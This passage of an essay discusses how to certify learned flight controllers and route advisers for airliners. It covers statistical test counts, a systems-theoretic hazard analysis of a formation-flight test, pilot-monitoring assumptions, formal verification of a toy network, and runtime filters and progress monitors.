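Testing the sequences together would take far fewer trials but could miss an unreliable one. If all 1,000 are equally common and 999 never fail, the remaining one can fail once in 10,000 attempts while the overall failure rate stays at one in ten million. That sequence might be "new destination, new floor, cancel the floor", which a crew could easily need in a diversion.

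A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim to about 47 million. If the engineers retrain the policy to fix the problem, they should start counting again, because the retrained policy is a new one.

No airline could fly two million test flights, but a simulator could run the 30 million trials. At one minute each, they would take 57 years on one simulator, or about three weeks on 1,000. It is harder to establish that the simulator behaves like the aircraft. A short sensor delay was enough to disrupt one of El Hariry and colleagues' policies, so a policy could pass 30 million trials in a simulator without such a delay and then fly badly on its first real turn. More trials in the same simulator wouldn't reveal this, so I would give more weight to a few hundred real flights chosen to check the simulator than to another 30 million runs.

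### Working out what to prove

Engineers also need to decide which failures to look for. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) does this for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A filter would keep the wingman clear of the leader and inside a geofence, and a safety pilot would be aboard.

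They listed the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them, then drew a diagram of who sends commands to whom. For each command, they considered what would happen if it was missing, if somebody sent it in the wrong situation, if it came too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or not long enough. Each dangerous answer led to one or more requirements, and several of these concern directives:

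- The wingman must not move to a commanded position that would be unsafe, and the leader must double-check that the position sent was the right one.
- The crew may need to change the geofence in flight. Before the new boundary reaches the filter, a program must check that the aircraft is far enough away to respect it, and tell the pilot if it isn't. The change takes effect while the safety pilot is flying.
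- If the filter fails to correct a dangerous command because of an error, it must tell the pilot, and control must pass to the pilot automatically.
- The safety pilot must know which preferences the filter doesn't protect, such as staying out of the leader's jet wash.

Checking the second requirement would reveal when an airliner is already too close to a newly closed area to avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues worked through the commands before anyone had built the system and found that this check was needed.

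The analysis sets out what engineers need to prove but doesn't prove it. Some requirements, such as "reasonable tolerance for small delays", are still vague, and the designers would have to decide how often the filter may miss a danger or intervene needlessly.

It also treats failure to carry out the planned operation as a loss to the mission, not as a danger to people or aircraft. That is reasonable for a test with a safety pilot aboard, since an aircraft that never joins the formation can fly home. On an airliner, if the controller kept flying to the old destination, a sick passenger could die or the aircraft could run short of fuel. An analysis for an airliner would have to list ignoring a changed goal as a safety hazard with its own requirements.

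### Testing the pilot and the assistant together

Existing US rules for airliners require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Neogi and colleagues say that these rules and the standards for safety analysis both treat the aircraft as a tool in the hands of a responsible pilot. Safety analysts must describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure, and for a conventional cockpit they can often draw on decades of experience.

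That experience can mislead them. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two SAE committees to improve how safety analyses deal with crew behaviour. Neogi and colleagues found no well-established industry document on how to validate assumptions about crew behaviour. A learned assistant would add assumptions that have no track record, such as that a captain will notice within ten seconds that the aircraft is still heading for the old airport.

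Experiments can test whether pilots notice in time when the assistant misses a directive, but they are small. If all 20 pilots in an experiment noticed, the true share who would not could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A safety case shouldn't depend on the pilot catching every missed directive, so the assistant also needs an alert that doesn't rely on its learned part. *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025) calls for research on how the whole team performs, as well as on whether its learned components are correct and harmless.

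### Verify the network

Formal verification proves a statement about a network for every input in a range, including inputs that nobody tested. Take a toy network that receives the aircraft's height above the floor, *m*, in hundreds of feet, and commands a climb rate, *v*, in thousands of feet per minute:

*p* = max(0, 2 − *m*), *q* = max(0, *m* − 0.5), *v* = *p* − *q*.

Between 0 and 100 feet above the floor, *p* is at least 1 and *q* is at most 0.5. So *v* is at least 0.5, and the network always commands a climb of 500 feet per minute or more.

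Each "max" operation can be in one of two states, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools can rule out most of these in large groups. They have worked on small collision-avoidance networks, and have found cases in which such a network didn't turn away from approaching traffic. Verifying a language model with billions of weights is a far larger problem.

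With this method, engineers could prove that, from level flight, the network banks right for every selected heading between 10 and 90 degrees to the right. This would rule out a policy that ignores the heading input in those conditions, or that starts a 30-degree turn correctly but not a 30.1-degree one. But the proof covers only how the turn begins. Reaching a new airport half an hour away takes 18,000 commands at ten per second, and proving that the aircraft gets there would also require a model of the aircraft and the wind. A preference such as "a smooth ride matters more than five minutes" is even harder to verify, because somebody first has to define what counts as following it.

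### Confine the network

A developer has to prove much less about the network if a verified filter surrounds it, because the filter keeps the aircraft within its limits as long as the filter's assumptions hold. EASA's 2024 paper doesn't allow lower assurance levels for items inside a machine-learning component, and it is unclear how much, if at all, an outside filter would reduce what European regulators require of the component itself.

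The filter doesn't prove that the network follows changed goals or preferences. Designers could partly address changed goals by adding a second monitor that checks progress. For example, if the planned distance to the new airport hasn't started to fall within two minutes, control could pass to a conventional autopilot following the stored route. Engineers could then certify that the aircraft either makes progress towards the new goal or stops using the network. The aircraft could still fly the wrong way for up to two minutes, and the monitor would need an exception for detours around storms.

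### Keep it advisory

An adviser is the easiest of the three to certify, because a conventional program can check its advice before the pilot decides whether to follow it. A route is a list of waypoints, so the program can check whether it ends at the airport the captain named, stays above the minimum altitude and avoids closed airspace. The program could also test whether the adviser follows a preference for a smoother ride, by requesting one route with the preference and one without and comparing the forecast turbulence.

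These checks don't show whether the adviser left out a better route. EASA still counts a system as Level 1B if it shows only some of the possible options, so the captain may never see the airport they would have chosen. The pilot also has to examine the advice, which the pilots in Layton's study often failed to do when the computer gave them a finished route.

For now, I think the easiest design to certify is one in which a learned adviser proposes routes and a conventional autopilot flies them only after they pass these checks and the captain approves them. Following the new destination then depends on software that engineers already know how to certify. However, the learned part can't react by itself between approvals, for instance when the storm moves.
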